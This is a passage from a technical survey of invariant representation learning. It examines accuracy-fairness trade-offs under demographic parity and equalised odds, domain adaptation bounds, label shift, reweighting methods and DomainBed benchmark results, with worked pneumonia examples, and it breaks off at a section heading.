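Whether to reconstruct the input is a separate choice from whether to use adversarial removal or disentanglement. LAFTR reconstructs its input to help with later tasks, but also stores details that the current label does not need. Sarhan and colleagues list the need for a target label as a limitation of their method and suggest reconstruction as a remedy. The two approaches have not been compared fairly on later tasks. Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR's reuse on medical records, while Creager and colleagues tested the Flexibly Fair VAE on other data and against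 other autoencoders.

A decoder also lets developers check the code visually by swapping one block between two faces. This can expose a badly mixed code, but only a probe can test whether S is gone. When Klein and Nabi doubled their probe's size, its accuracy at naming the celebrity rose slightly, from 0.7% to 0.9%, but random guessing among the 10,177 celebrities would be right only about 0.01% of the time.

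## What does invariance cost when outcomes differ between groups or domains?

Suppose 30% of a hospital's male patients and 10% of its female patients have pneumonia. A classifier that flags the same share of each sex must make mistakes, even if every image shows the disease clearly. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that such a classifier's error rates on the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates, here 20 percentage points. McNamara, Ong and Williamson published similar bounds the same year.

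### The base-rate bound

Suppose a classifier flags a share r of a group with base rate π. Each missed patient lowers r and each false alarm raises it, so r − π equals the false alarms minus the missed patients, both as shares of the whole group. The error rate e is the sum of these two shares, so e is at least |r − π|.

Under demographic parity, r is the same in both groups, and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

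The last step holds because the route from π₀ to π₁ by way of r cannot be shorter than the direct one.

In the example, suppose the classifier flags 20% of each sex. Of 100 men, 30 are ill but it flags only 20, so it misses at least 10. Of 100 women, 10 are ill but it flags 20, so at least 10 are false alarms. The error rate is at least 10% for each sex, and the two rates sum to at least 20 percentage points. Even a classifier with perfect information about who is ill can do no better if it must flag 20% of each sex. It flags 20 ill men, all 10 ill women and 10 healthy women, so its true positive rate is 67% for men and 100% for women.

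Changing the common rate only shifts errors from one group to the other. At 10%, the classifier can be right about every woman but misses 20 of the 30 ill men. At 30%, it can be right about every man but raises 20 false alarms per 100 women. The overall error rate can hide this difference between groups. If only a tenth of the patients are women, the second classifier is wrong about 2% of patients, although one woman in five gets a false alarm.

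The bound counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error, which matters if the records are biased. If 30% of the women were in fact ill and doctors had missed two thirds of them, a classifier that flagged exactly the ill patients would satisfy parity, and its 20 percentage points of measured error would come entirely from the doctors' missed diagnoses.

Approximate parity lowers the bound. If the predicted positive rates differ by 8 points, the errors must sum to at least 20 − 8 = 12 points. In another version of the theorem, the amount to subtract is the *total variation* between the two groups' distributions of Z, which equals the score of LAFTR's best possible adversary. In the example, the bound therefore requires errors only if the encoder hides sex well enough to push that score below 0.2.

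Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. The table gives their results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

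Errors rose as the parity gap shrank, but the bound explains little of the rise. Exact parity requires the errors to sum to at least 19.7 points, and the ordinary classifier's errors already summed to well above that. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4, so most of that further loss probably came from how the network trained, not from the base rates.

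Zhao and Gordon also proved that matching the groups' representations brings their overall error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On Adult, however, the gap between men's and women's error rates barely changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at its highest weight. They attribute this to noise in the labels and differences between the best rules for men and women.

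### The same bound for two hospitals

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a matching result for a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain. Let d be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two domains, d(Y) for their labels and d(Z) for their representations. If d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z), then

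source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))².

The formula resembles the fairness bound because both proofs use the same argument. The distance between the source and target label distributions is at most the sum of three distances, from source labels to source predictions, from source predictions to target predictions, and from target predictions to target labels. The source error bounds the first distance and the target error bounds the last. The middle distance is at most d(Z), because predictions computed from Z cannot differ between domains more than Z does. If Z is invariant, the middle distance is zero, so the two errors must add up to at least the distance between the label distributions.

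Pneumonia rates are 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. The divergence between these label distributions is 0.16 bits, so with an invariant Z the errors at the two hospitals sum to at least 8 percentage points. The fairness proof does not depend on S being a group of people, so it also applies here, and it gives a much stronger bound of 33 points. A model that was always right at Mount Sinai would flag 34.2% of its patients. With an invariant Z, it would also flag 34.2% of the NIH's patients, nearly all of them wrongly. Training lowers the error at the labelled hospital, so the unavoidable mistakes end up at the other one, where the developers have no labels with which to detect them.

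Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved that using a separate encoder for each hospital does not help. Separate thresholds do help, because the bound assumes that both hospitals use the same head. A hospital that knows its own pneumonia rate can adjust its cut-off, and an encoder that ranks patients correctly within each hospital then need not cause any errors. This does not work for demographic parity, because separate thresholds for men and women would bring back the unequal positive rates.

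Equal base rates do not guarantee success either. Suppose X is a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The label is positive above −½ in the source and below 1½ in the target, so the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains. Suppose the encoder then adds 1 to the source's numbers and subtracts 1 from the target's. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is perfectly invariant, and half the labels are positive in each. But the upper half of the interval is positive in the source and negative in the target. Whatever a head predicts for a given Z is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, and its two error rates always sum to 100%. The lower bound for this case is zero, so it can be very loose.

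In experiments with three collections of digit images, domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on the target within the first ten iterations. It then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This is consistent with the bound, because the mix of digits differs between the collections. Reversed labels, as in the example above, could produce the same pattern.

### Matching within each class

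A class-conditional encoder avoids both bounds. A perfect classifier has the same distribution of outputs in every group among ill people, and likewise among healthy people, so class-conditional invariance does not rule it out. In the paper that introduced two adversaries for fairness, Zhao and colleagues proved that the parity gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap under this form of invariance.

In domain adaptation, the target domain has no labels, so Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimate its base rates in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. In the earlier example, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it had a clouded lung at both hospitals. If 10.7% of patients at the unlabelled hospital have a clouded lung, and p is that hospital's pneumonia rate, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.107, so p = 1%.

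If pneumonia affects 30% of patients at the labelled hospital and an estimated 1% at the unlabelled one, the method weights the labelled hospital's pneumonia cases by 0.01/0.30, or one thirtieth, and its healthy patients by 0.99/0.70, or 1.41. The adversary compares the unlabelled hospital with this reweighted version of the labelled one, so it no longer penalises the encoder for the difference in base rates. In Tachet des Combes and colleagues' experiments, reweighting improved three existing methods, with the largest gains when the label distributions differed widely. The estimate depends on clouded lungs being equally common among ill patients at both hospitals, which is the invariance the method is trying to produce.

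### The criteria that each form rules out

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) combines the link between invariance and fairness criteria with earlier theorems about which criteria can hold together. Each form of invariance guarantees one of three fairness criteria. When base rates differ between groups, meeting that criterion rules out the other two, apart from a few special cases.

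| Form of invariance | Guarantees | Rules out | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Demographic parity | Equalised odds; calibration by group | Equalised odds can hold if the predictions are unrelated to the label |
| Class-conditional | Equalised odds | Demographic parity; calibration by group | Parity can hold if the predictions are unrelated to the label; calibration can hold if they are always right |

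Under class-conditional invariance, the size of the demographic parity gap depends partly on the groups' base rates. If 30% of men and 10% of women have pneumonia, a classifier that flags clouded lungs, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, flags 31% of men and 17% of women. This 14-point gap is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the true and false positive rates. The same relationship holds for any classifier with equalised odds. When base rates differ, such a classifier can therefore satisfy demographic parity only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which would make it useless.

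### Differences hidden within a class

Class-conditional invariance can also remove useful information when people with the same label differ across groups in ways that matter. Suppose that 80 of 100 ill women have mild pneumonia and 20 have severe pneumonia, while for 100 ill men the numbers are reversed. If Z records severity, it helps predict sex among ill patients, which class-conditional invariance does not allow.

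The encoder can satisfy the condition by dropping severity from Z, but then nobody can use Z to decide whom to treat first. Or it can keep a "high" and a "low" value and give 80 patients of each sex the high one. These are the 80 severe cases among men, but among women they have to include 60 mild cases as well as the 20 severe ones. A high value then means severe disease in a man, but in a woman it means mild disease three times out of four.

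Parikh and colleagues point out that enforcing invariance in this way can mean treating similar patients differently because of their sex. They distinguish this from requiring that a model's prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex changed. A model that meets this requirement can still flag more men than women if more men are ill. But the requirement is hard to define for X-rays, because changing a patient's sex would also change their anatomy and possibly how the disease looks.

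### Seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested these trade-offs with 1,860 training runs. Of these, 1,800 used five tabular datasets: the Adult income records, a Dutch census, American neighbourhood crime rates, Taiwanese credit records, and the COMPAS records of American defendants. The other 60 used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect an enlarged heart and oedema (fluid in the lungs). S was sex, race or a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

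To vary the base rates, they ran the tabular tasks on the original data, on data with equal base rates, and on data with 50% or 75% of the positive cases deleted from the group with the lower rate. They removed S with marginal and class-conditional versions of fair normalising flows, then trained five kinds of probe on held-out data to measure what was left.

The table covers the 50% condition. The odds gap is the equalised odds gap, and the marginal and class-conditional columns each use their strongest invariance setting.

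| Task | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: class-conditional | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: marginal | Odds gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
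| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal alignment cut the parity gap to between 0.01 and 0.05 on every task. The trade-off was clearest on the Dutch data, where the task was to predict who has a high-level occupation. In the training data, 20% of women and 62% of men did. The parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The scores also became less accurate as probabilities. With the same distribution of scores for both sexes, the model overestimated women's chances by 0.22 on average and underestimated men's by about as much.

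Marginal alignment also made sex slightly easier to detect among people with the same label. The best probe's AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on the Dutch data and from 0.62 to 0.69 on the credit data. The pneumonia example shows how this happens. Its best classifier flags men and women at the same rate overall, but it flags every ill woman, so any ill patient it misses must be a man.

Much of the accuracy lost on the Dutch data came from aligning Z rather than from parity itself. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score, the parity gap was just as small, but AUROC fell to 0.81 instead of 0.71. The odds gap was still 0.26. A developer who needs equal positive rates from a single head can therefore lose less accuracy by adjusting that head's output, whereas an invariant Z also covers heads trained later.

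On average, class-conditional alignment kept AUROC within 0.03 of ordinary training and narrowed the odds gap on every task except crime, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases. But the paper's results for individual runs conflict with these averages. On Adult, the average odds gap is 0.08, but the individual runs range from 0.41 to 0.48. On the Dutch data, the average is 0.03, but the runs range from 0.06 to 0.07. The averages for marginal alignment match its individual runs, so its harm on these two datasets is better established than the benefit of class-conditional alignment.

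### Where marginal alignment helped

Parikh and colleagues conclude that marginal invariance is generally a mistake unless base rates are nearly equal. But in their own experiments, marginal alignment narrowed the odds gap on both X-ray tasks and on COMPAS, although they consider the COMPAS difference small enough to be variation between runs.

On the X-rays, ordinary training had probably exaggerated a real difference between the sexes. In the test images, 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men had oedema, a gap of 10 points, but the ordinary model's positive rates differed by 15 points. If a model's true positive rate is about 50 points above its false positive rate, its positive rates for women and men would differ by only about 5 points under equalised odds. Removing some information about sex therefore brought the model closer to equalised odds, and removing too much took it past that point.

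The results at half strength, with the invariance weight at 0.5, fit this explanation. Marginal alignment left a parity gap of 0.07 and an odds gap of only 0.02, about as small as the best class-conditional result, and AUROC hardly changed. On the Dutch data, ordinary training had not exaggerated the difference much, so there was little to correct. The Adult results do not fit, because the ordinary model's parity gap was far too wide, yet marginal alignment still increased the odds gap.

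The results also depend on the threshold. The table uses the cut-off that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, marginal alignment narrowed the odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets and widened it only on the Dutch data (from 0.06 to 0.22). On Adult, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06, but mostly because the model gave very few positive predictions. Its accuracy of 78% was hardly better than predicting a low income for everybody.

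None of these models was fully invariant. After marginal alignment, the best probe still predicted sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. The X-ray results therefore show the downside of removing most, but not all, of the information about sex. In a separate exploratory study with a single run per setting, the methods that brought a probe close to chance on oedema lowered diagnostic AUROC from 0.84 to between 0.75 and 0.83.

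Domain-adversarial training removed much less information about sex. Probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the odds gap on oedema was 0.03, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training. Parikh and colleagues suggest that many reported benefits of "invariance" arise because the penalty discourages the model from relying too heavily on sex without removing the information. This would explain why earlier studies found gains that, in theory, full invariance should destroy.

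### When base rates change later

Base rates can change after training, for example when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria that detect more cases in one group. If 10% of men and 10% of women have pneumonia, the classifier that flags clouded lungs flags 17% of each sex and satisfies both parity and equalised odds. If the rate among men rises to 30%, it flags 31% of men and no longer satisfies parity, but its true and false positive rates are still equal for men and women.

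Parikh and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the distribution of inputs within each group and label stays the same, class-conditional invariance holds under any change in base rates, whereas marginal invariance generally does not. They checked this by training on data with equal base rates and testing on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

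The test changed the base rates by deleting cases at random, so it met the theorem's condition by design. New diagnostic criteria could easily violate that condition, for instance if the newly detected cases were milder and looked different on an X-ray.

### Tracing the whole curve

The bounds give the unavoidable error at a given level of invariance, but not how close an encoder can get to it. When developers plot training results at several weights λ, each point also depends on how well that run went. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the best encoder at each λ directly, without an adversary or repeated gradient steps.

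They restrict the encoder to *kernel* functions, which score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. With a suitable similarity measure, such functions can approximate almost any encoder. For each λ between 0 and 1, the method maximises

(1 − λ) × Dep(Z,Y) − λ × Dep(Z,S).

Here Dep(Z,S) adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and a large family of functions of S. When S has two values, this sum measures how far apart the two groups' averages are on each coordinate. Dep(Z,Y) does the same for the label and replaces the usual prediction loss. The coordinates must have unit variance and be uncorrelated with one another, so the encoder cannot raise its score by enlarging or repeating a useful feature.

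Both parts of the objective are quadratic in the encoder's weights, so the problem reduces to a standard calculation in linear algebra, a generalised eigenvalue problem:

[(1 − λ)A_Y − λA_S] f = τ C f.

The matrices A_Y and A_S measure how strongly a candidate coordinate f varies with the label and with S. C measures the coordinate's variance, plus a small term for numerical stability. Each solution f contributes a net amount τ to the objective, and the best encoder keeps the coordinates whose τ is not negative.

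Suppose an X-ray has three uncorrelated features. Clouding has a dependence of 0.5 on the diagnosis and 0 on sex, chest width has 0 and 0.6, and heart size has 0.3 and 0.2. At λ = 0.5, their contributions are 0.25, −0.30 and 0.05, so the encoder keeps clouding and heart size. Above λ = 0.6, the penalty for what heart size reveals about sex outweighs its benefit for the diagnosis, so the encoder keeps only clouding. The best length of Z therefore shrinks as λ rises. Sadeghi and colleagues found this pattern on synthetic data and on New York census records, where they predicted employment while trying to hide age. Adversarial methods usually fix the length of Z in advance.

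The solution is the true optimum for this objective, which adversarial training isn't guaranteed to find. Sadeghi and colleagues also prove that the best value on a sample approaches the best value for the population as the sample grows, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

However, the curve is the best possible only for this measure of dependence. Dep(Z,S) detects every kind of dependence if Z and the functions of S are approximately jointly normal. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable when Z is a short summary of very many similarities. If it fails, Dep(Z,S) detects only differences in averages. In the earlier example of two hospitals whose distributions of Z differ but have equal averages, Dep(Z,S) would be zero even though Z identifies the hospital with certainty.

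Kernel functions also work poorly on raw pixels, so for photographs of faces, Sadeghi and colleagues first trained an ordinary network to predict the label, then applied their method to the 256 numbers the network produced. The curve shows the best trade-off available from those numbers, so a network trained from the start to hide S might do better.

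## When does invariance carry accuracy to a new domain?

Developers who remove information about the hospital from Z accept some loss of accuracy in the hope of a larger gain at a hospital that gave them no labels. Their main theoretical support is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 and that underlies domain-adversarial training. It limits the error on the target domain by the sum of three terms: the error on the source domain, the distance between the two domains' representations, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. Alignment can shrink the first two terms while increasing the third, which nobody can measure without target labels.

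### The bound on target error

Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the data grow, every head satisfies

target error ≤ source error + D + J.

Any two heads disagree at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain. D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of heads. J is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single head can reach.

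The proof compares a head h with the best joint head, whose source and target errors sum to J. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either the joint head is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's target error is at most the joint head's target error plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. In the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Therefore h's target error is at most its source error plus D plus J.

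Training lowers the source error and D, but developers usually just hope that J is small. J depends on the encoder as well as the two hospitals, because the head sees only Z, so J can change at every training step. For example, an encoder that gives every patient the same Z brings D to zero but makes J large. That failure is easy to spot because the source error is also large.

### Perfect alignment, reversed labels

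In the last section's example of reversed labels, the source error gives no such warning. The encoder maps both a positive source patient at −0.3 and a negative target patient at 1.7 to 0.7. The head "positive above ½" then has no source error and D is 0, yet the head is wrong about every target patient. J rises from 0 on the raw numbers to 1 after encoding, so the bound still holds but allows any target error.

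An encoder that reflected the target's numbers, sending x to 2 − x, would have worked. The target would again fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and its positive patients would land above ½ with the source's. The two encoders have the same source error and the same D, so nothing in training favours the good one. More generally, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that infinitely many ways of labelling the target fit the same unlabelled data, so some assumption has to connect the domains.

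Zhao and colleagues, who constructed the reversed-label example, replaced J with a third term that is easier to interpret. It measures how often the two domains' true labelling rules disagree, taking the smaller of the rates on source and target inputs. In the example, the term is ½ on the raw numbers, because the target's rule would label every source patient positive, and 1 after the shift. It doesn't depend on which heads the developer allows, but computing it still requires target labels.

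If both domains label identical inputs identically, the third term is zero on the inputs X but may not be zero on the representations Z. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, note that the encoder must be one-to-one to preserve this property. But by the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues, a one-to-one encoder removes no information about the domain, so alignment has to merge different inputs. Whether it helps depends on whether the merged inputs share a label.

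### Label shift and conditional shift

Under *label shift*, the base rates differ between domains, but patients with the same diagnosis look alike in both. Under *conditional shift*, patients with the same diagnosis look different. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs differs, but the same input has the same chance of being positive in both domains. Ng and colleagues distinguish the three by where the change occurs in the chain of causes. A change in the causes of Y, such as more smokers among the patients, produces covariate shift. A change in Y itself, such as an epidemic, produces label shift. A change in the effects of Y, such as a scanner that renders diseased lungs differently, produces conditional shift.

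Suppose again that 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others have a clouded lung at hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia. If hospital B differs only in that 1% of its patients have pneumonia, the 80% and 10% still hold, and a new cut-off corrects the model's decisions. If B instead has the same 30% rate as A, but its scanner shows clouding in 50% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of the others, a clouded lung means a 42% chance of pneumonia, compared with 77% at A. A developer who wrongly assumed label shift would see that 36% of B's patients have clouded lungs and conclude that 37% have pneumonia, rather than 30%.

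Aligning the distribution of Z works badly under label shift because, as the last section showed, matching distributions with different base rates forces errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that, with handwritten digits, the encoder matched the proportions by moving target digits from classes that were more common than in the source onto the codes of classes that were less common.

### Matching each class separately

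Their remedy relies on *generalised label shift*, which is class-conditional invariance of Z between source and target. Patients with the same diagnosis may look different at the two hospitals, provided that the encoder gives them the same distribution of Z.

If generalised label shift holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the head's worst error rate within any class, which developers can measure with source labels alone. The clouded-lung rule misses 20% of ill patients and flags 10% of healthy ones, so its source and target errors add up to at most 40%. With pneumonia rates of 30% and 1% in the two domains, the errors are 13% and about 10%.

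Some methods penalise differences between domains both in the overall distribution of the representation Z and in its distribution within each class. Luo and Ren prove that the two differences can't normally both be zero under label shift, because the overall distribution is a mixture of the class distributions, weighted by class frequency.

A class-conditional adversary needs a substitute for the target's missing labels. One method, CDAN, uses the head's predicted class probabilities, multiplying them by Z to form the adversary's input. The reweighting method from the last section needs only an estimate of the target's base rates. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested it on 100 digit tasks with different mixes of classes. Reweighted DANN beat plain DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and reweighted CDAN beat plain CDAN on 94, by 2.3 points.

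On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household objects in four styles, reweighting added 2.7 points to DANN. The researchers then deleted 70% of the source images from half the classes to widen the difference in base rates. Plain DANN scored 51.8%, hardly above the 51.3% of a model with no adaptation. Reweighting raised DANN's score to 57.6%, or to 60.9% with the true base rates. All these results use each model's best target score during training, which a developer without target labels could not identify.

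Reweighting doesn't protect against reversed labels. In that example half the patients are positive in both domains, so the estimated weights are all 1 and the method reduces to plain alignment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted alignment produces generalised label shift if each class occupies its own region of Z and keeps that region in both domains. The classes don't keep their regions in the example, and checking whether they do requires target labels.

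### Guarantees for a domain nobody has seen

In domain generalisation the adversary compares only the training domains, so any guarantee for new domains has to assume something about where they come from. In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) assume that the k training domains are drawn at random, with replacement, from a finite pool of N possible domains. They treat the domain as a sensitive attribute, like sex or race in fairness research, and adapt the LAFTR method.

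The adversary predicts which domain each representation Z came from. Its score is the sum, over the k training domains, of the share of patients it classifies correctly in each. Random guessing gives a score of 1 and perfect identification gives k. The encoder minimises the average prediction error plus λ times this score.

Deng and colleagues prove that this objective converges as k grows, even though the adversary gains an output with every new domain. No adversary can tell apart two training hospitals of the same kind, so together they add no more to its score than one would. As k grows, the best adversary's score approaches the score it would get from distinguishing all N kinds. The minimum of this limit is 1, which the encoder reaches only if Z has the same distribution in every domain in the pool, including any that training missed. But the proof requires k to be much larger than N,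 and the number of patients per hospital to grow much faster than k.

A second theorem bounds the error in any single domain of the pool. Call a domain common if each draw picks it with probability at least p, and suppose that every domain is within a distance δ of a common one. Then, with high probability and apart from sampling error, the error in any domain is at most

(2/p) × average training error + δ.

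With p = 0.1, δ = 5 points and a training error of 1%, the limit is 25%. With a training error of 5%, it exceeds 100% and is useless. The formula covers every encoder and head and doesn't include the adversary's score, so it supports ordinary training as much as adversarial training. The distance compares only how often classifiers output "positive", so two hospitals with identical images and opposite labels would be at distance zero. The result therefore also needs the assumption that similar domains label similar patients alike.

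Training on more domains improved accuracy in these experiments. On synthetic data modelled on biomedical studies, accuracy in a new domain rose from 90.6% with four training domains to 95.6% with ten. On a version of Colored MNIST, it rose from 86.1% with three to 97.7% with six. A random forest with no invariance penalty gained more from the extra synthetic domains, rising from 79.4% to 89.0%. The synthetic comparison lacks an ordinarily trained neural network, so the adversary's own contribution is unclear.

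### How many domains are enough?

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the gap in error between ordinary training and the best model available. Part of the bound shrinks with the total number of examples, and the rest shrinks only with the number of domains. At 90% confidence, one term of the second part is about 1.1 for six domains, which is more than the largest possible error rate. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 740 domains. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, but if the domains are hospitals, adding patients from the same six would not tighten this part. The paper concludes that a new method should either be proven to have a faster rate than ordinary training or be shown to produce models that can extrapolate to new domains.

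Recovering the underlying factors is also demanding. Ng and colleagues prove that a model can identify the factors relevant to Y, up to a reversible transformation, given 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of hidden factors and m is the number of direct links in the network that connects them. With ten factors and 15 links, the proof would need 36 domains, but the standard image benchmarks have three to six.

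With few domains, ordinary training can also choose the wrong model for a developer who wants to limit error in the worst domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example with two rules. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the second is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training pools the data and picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. The paper measures how many domains are needed using a quantity it calls the domain shattering dimension, which falls as the developer tolerates a higher error.

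Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, argues that stronger regularisation, which penalises complex models, can provide guarantees from little data. The key step of the proof looks wrong because it multiplies the tolerated error by the number of examples without rescaling the other side. Even if the proof were right, the bound would contain the distance between the training domains and the new one, which Zheng acknowledges nobody can reduce without data from the new domain.

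### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of domain generalisation methods and tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine of them in one testbed, DomainBed, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

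They also chose among the 20 settings in three ways. Suppose that a company has six hospitals and wants to pick λ for a seventh:

- It can set aside some patients from each of the six and keep the model that does best on them. This assumes that the seventh hospital resembles the six.
- It can leave out each hospital in turn, train on the other five, and keep the λ with the best average score on the hospitals left out. This assumes that hospitals are draws from a common pool, as Deng and colleagues do.
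- It can use labels from the seventh hospital. Developers can't do this in practice, but researchers use it to measure how much better selection could do.

The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain, in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | Patients set aside | Domains left out | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
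| CDANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, and both adversarial methods did slightly worse. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on all four datasets where they made that comparison. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might also benefit from these changes. Results varied between datasets, though. With patients set aside, DANN was 1.3 points better than ordinary training on VLCS, a collection of four photograph datasets, but 2.8 points worse on DomainNet, the largest of the seven.

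Colored MNIST shows why model selection matters so much. When settings were chosen on held-out data from the training domains, every method scored about 52%. When they were chosen using target labels, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So at least one of the 20 settings made invariant risk minimisation work, but the usual validation data couldn't be used to identify it, because colour is a useful shortcut in the training domains. Choosing settings on a left-out domain did even worse. The dataset has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and one for validation, each candidate model trains on a single domain. For ordinary training, this dataset alone accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost between the first and second columns.

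Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. A developer with unlabelled target data can use reverse validation, as Ganin and colleagues did, but domain generalisation has no equivalent.

### What later benchmarks found

Ordinary training has remained a strong baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews similar results from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, and from federated learning, where the data stay at separate sites. It also cites a test on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on ordinary training, so the difficulty isn't limited to unseen domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the DomainBed result as its reason for applying equally strict tests to models that combine several kinds of input.

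New papers still often reuse baseline scores from earlier work. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) does this for PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches: 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.7% for DANN and 82.6% for CDANN. Rankings based on reused scores compare new methods, tuned by their inventors, with old runs of the baselines.

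The best results of 2026 suggest that the choice of invariance matters. Behnam and Wang's method, which chooses among the three forms during training, leads on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. It can distinguish the forms only if the training domains differ in their inputs, in how each class looks and in how inputs relate to labels. A developer with data from two similar hospitals could not count on all three differences.

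### The effect of pretraining

For the five datasets without handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. On PACS, ordinary training scored 97.8% when photographs were the unseen domain, compared with 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. The network had already learned from photographs in ImageNet, so this domain was unseen only during fine-tuning.

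This probably explains part of ordinary training's strength. A network trained on very varied images may already represent different styles alike, leaving adversarial training little to improve. In the tests by Schott and colleagues described earlier, the pretrained network also did best by far when factors took values outside the training range. Today's large models have been trained on far more than ImageNet, so alignment will probably add even less on everyday pictures. This is less certain for medical scans, because public photographs include little that resembles them. Askari and Golnari also found that a general-purpose encoder can still hold detailed information about the patient's sex, so it may well hold information about the hospital too.

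Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They first train an encoder on unlabelled source and target images together. A contrastive loss trains it to give similar codes to two distorted copies of one image and different codes to different images, while an adversary is trained to tell the domains apart. They then freeze the encoder and train a head on source labels. The gains were clearest for networks trained from scratch, where the version built on a vision transformer beat the plain transformer on four of six transfers between sets of office photographs and on five of six on Office-Home.

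The contrastive loss may account for much of the improvement, since the comparison with a plain transformer doesn't isolate the adversary's effect. The theory also assumes that Z has the same relation to the label in both domains, an assumption that fails when labels are reversed.

### A case where only the adversary helped

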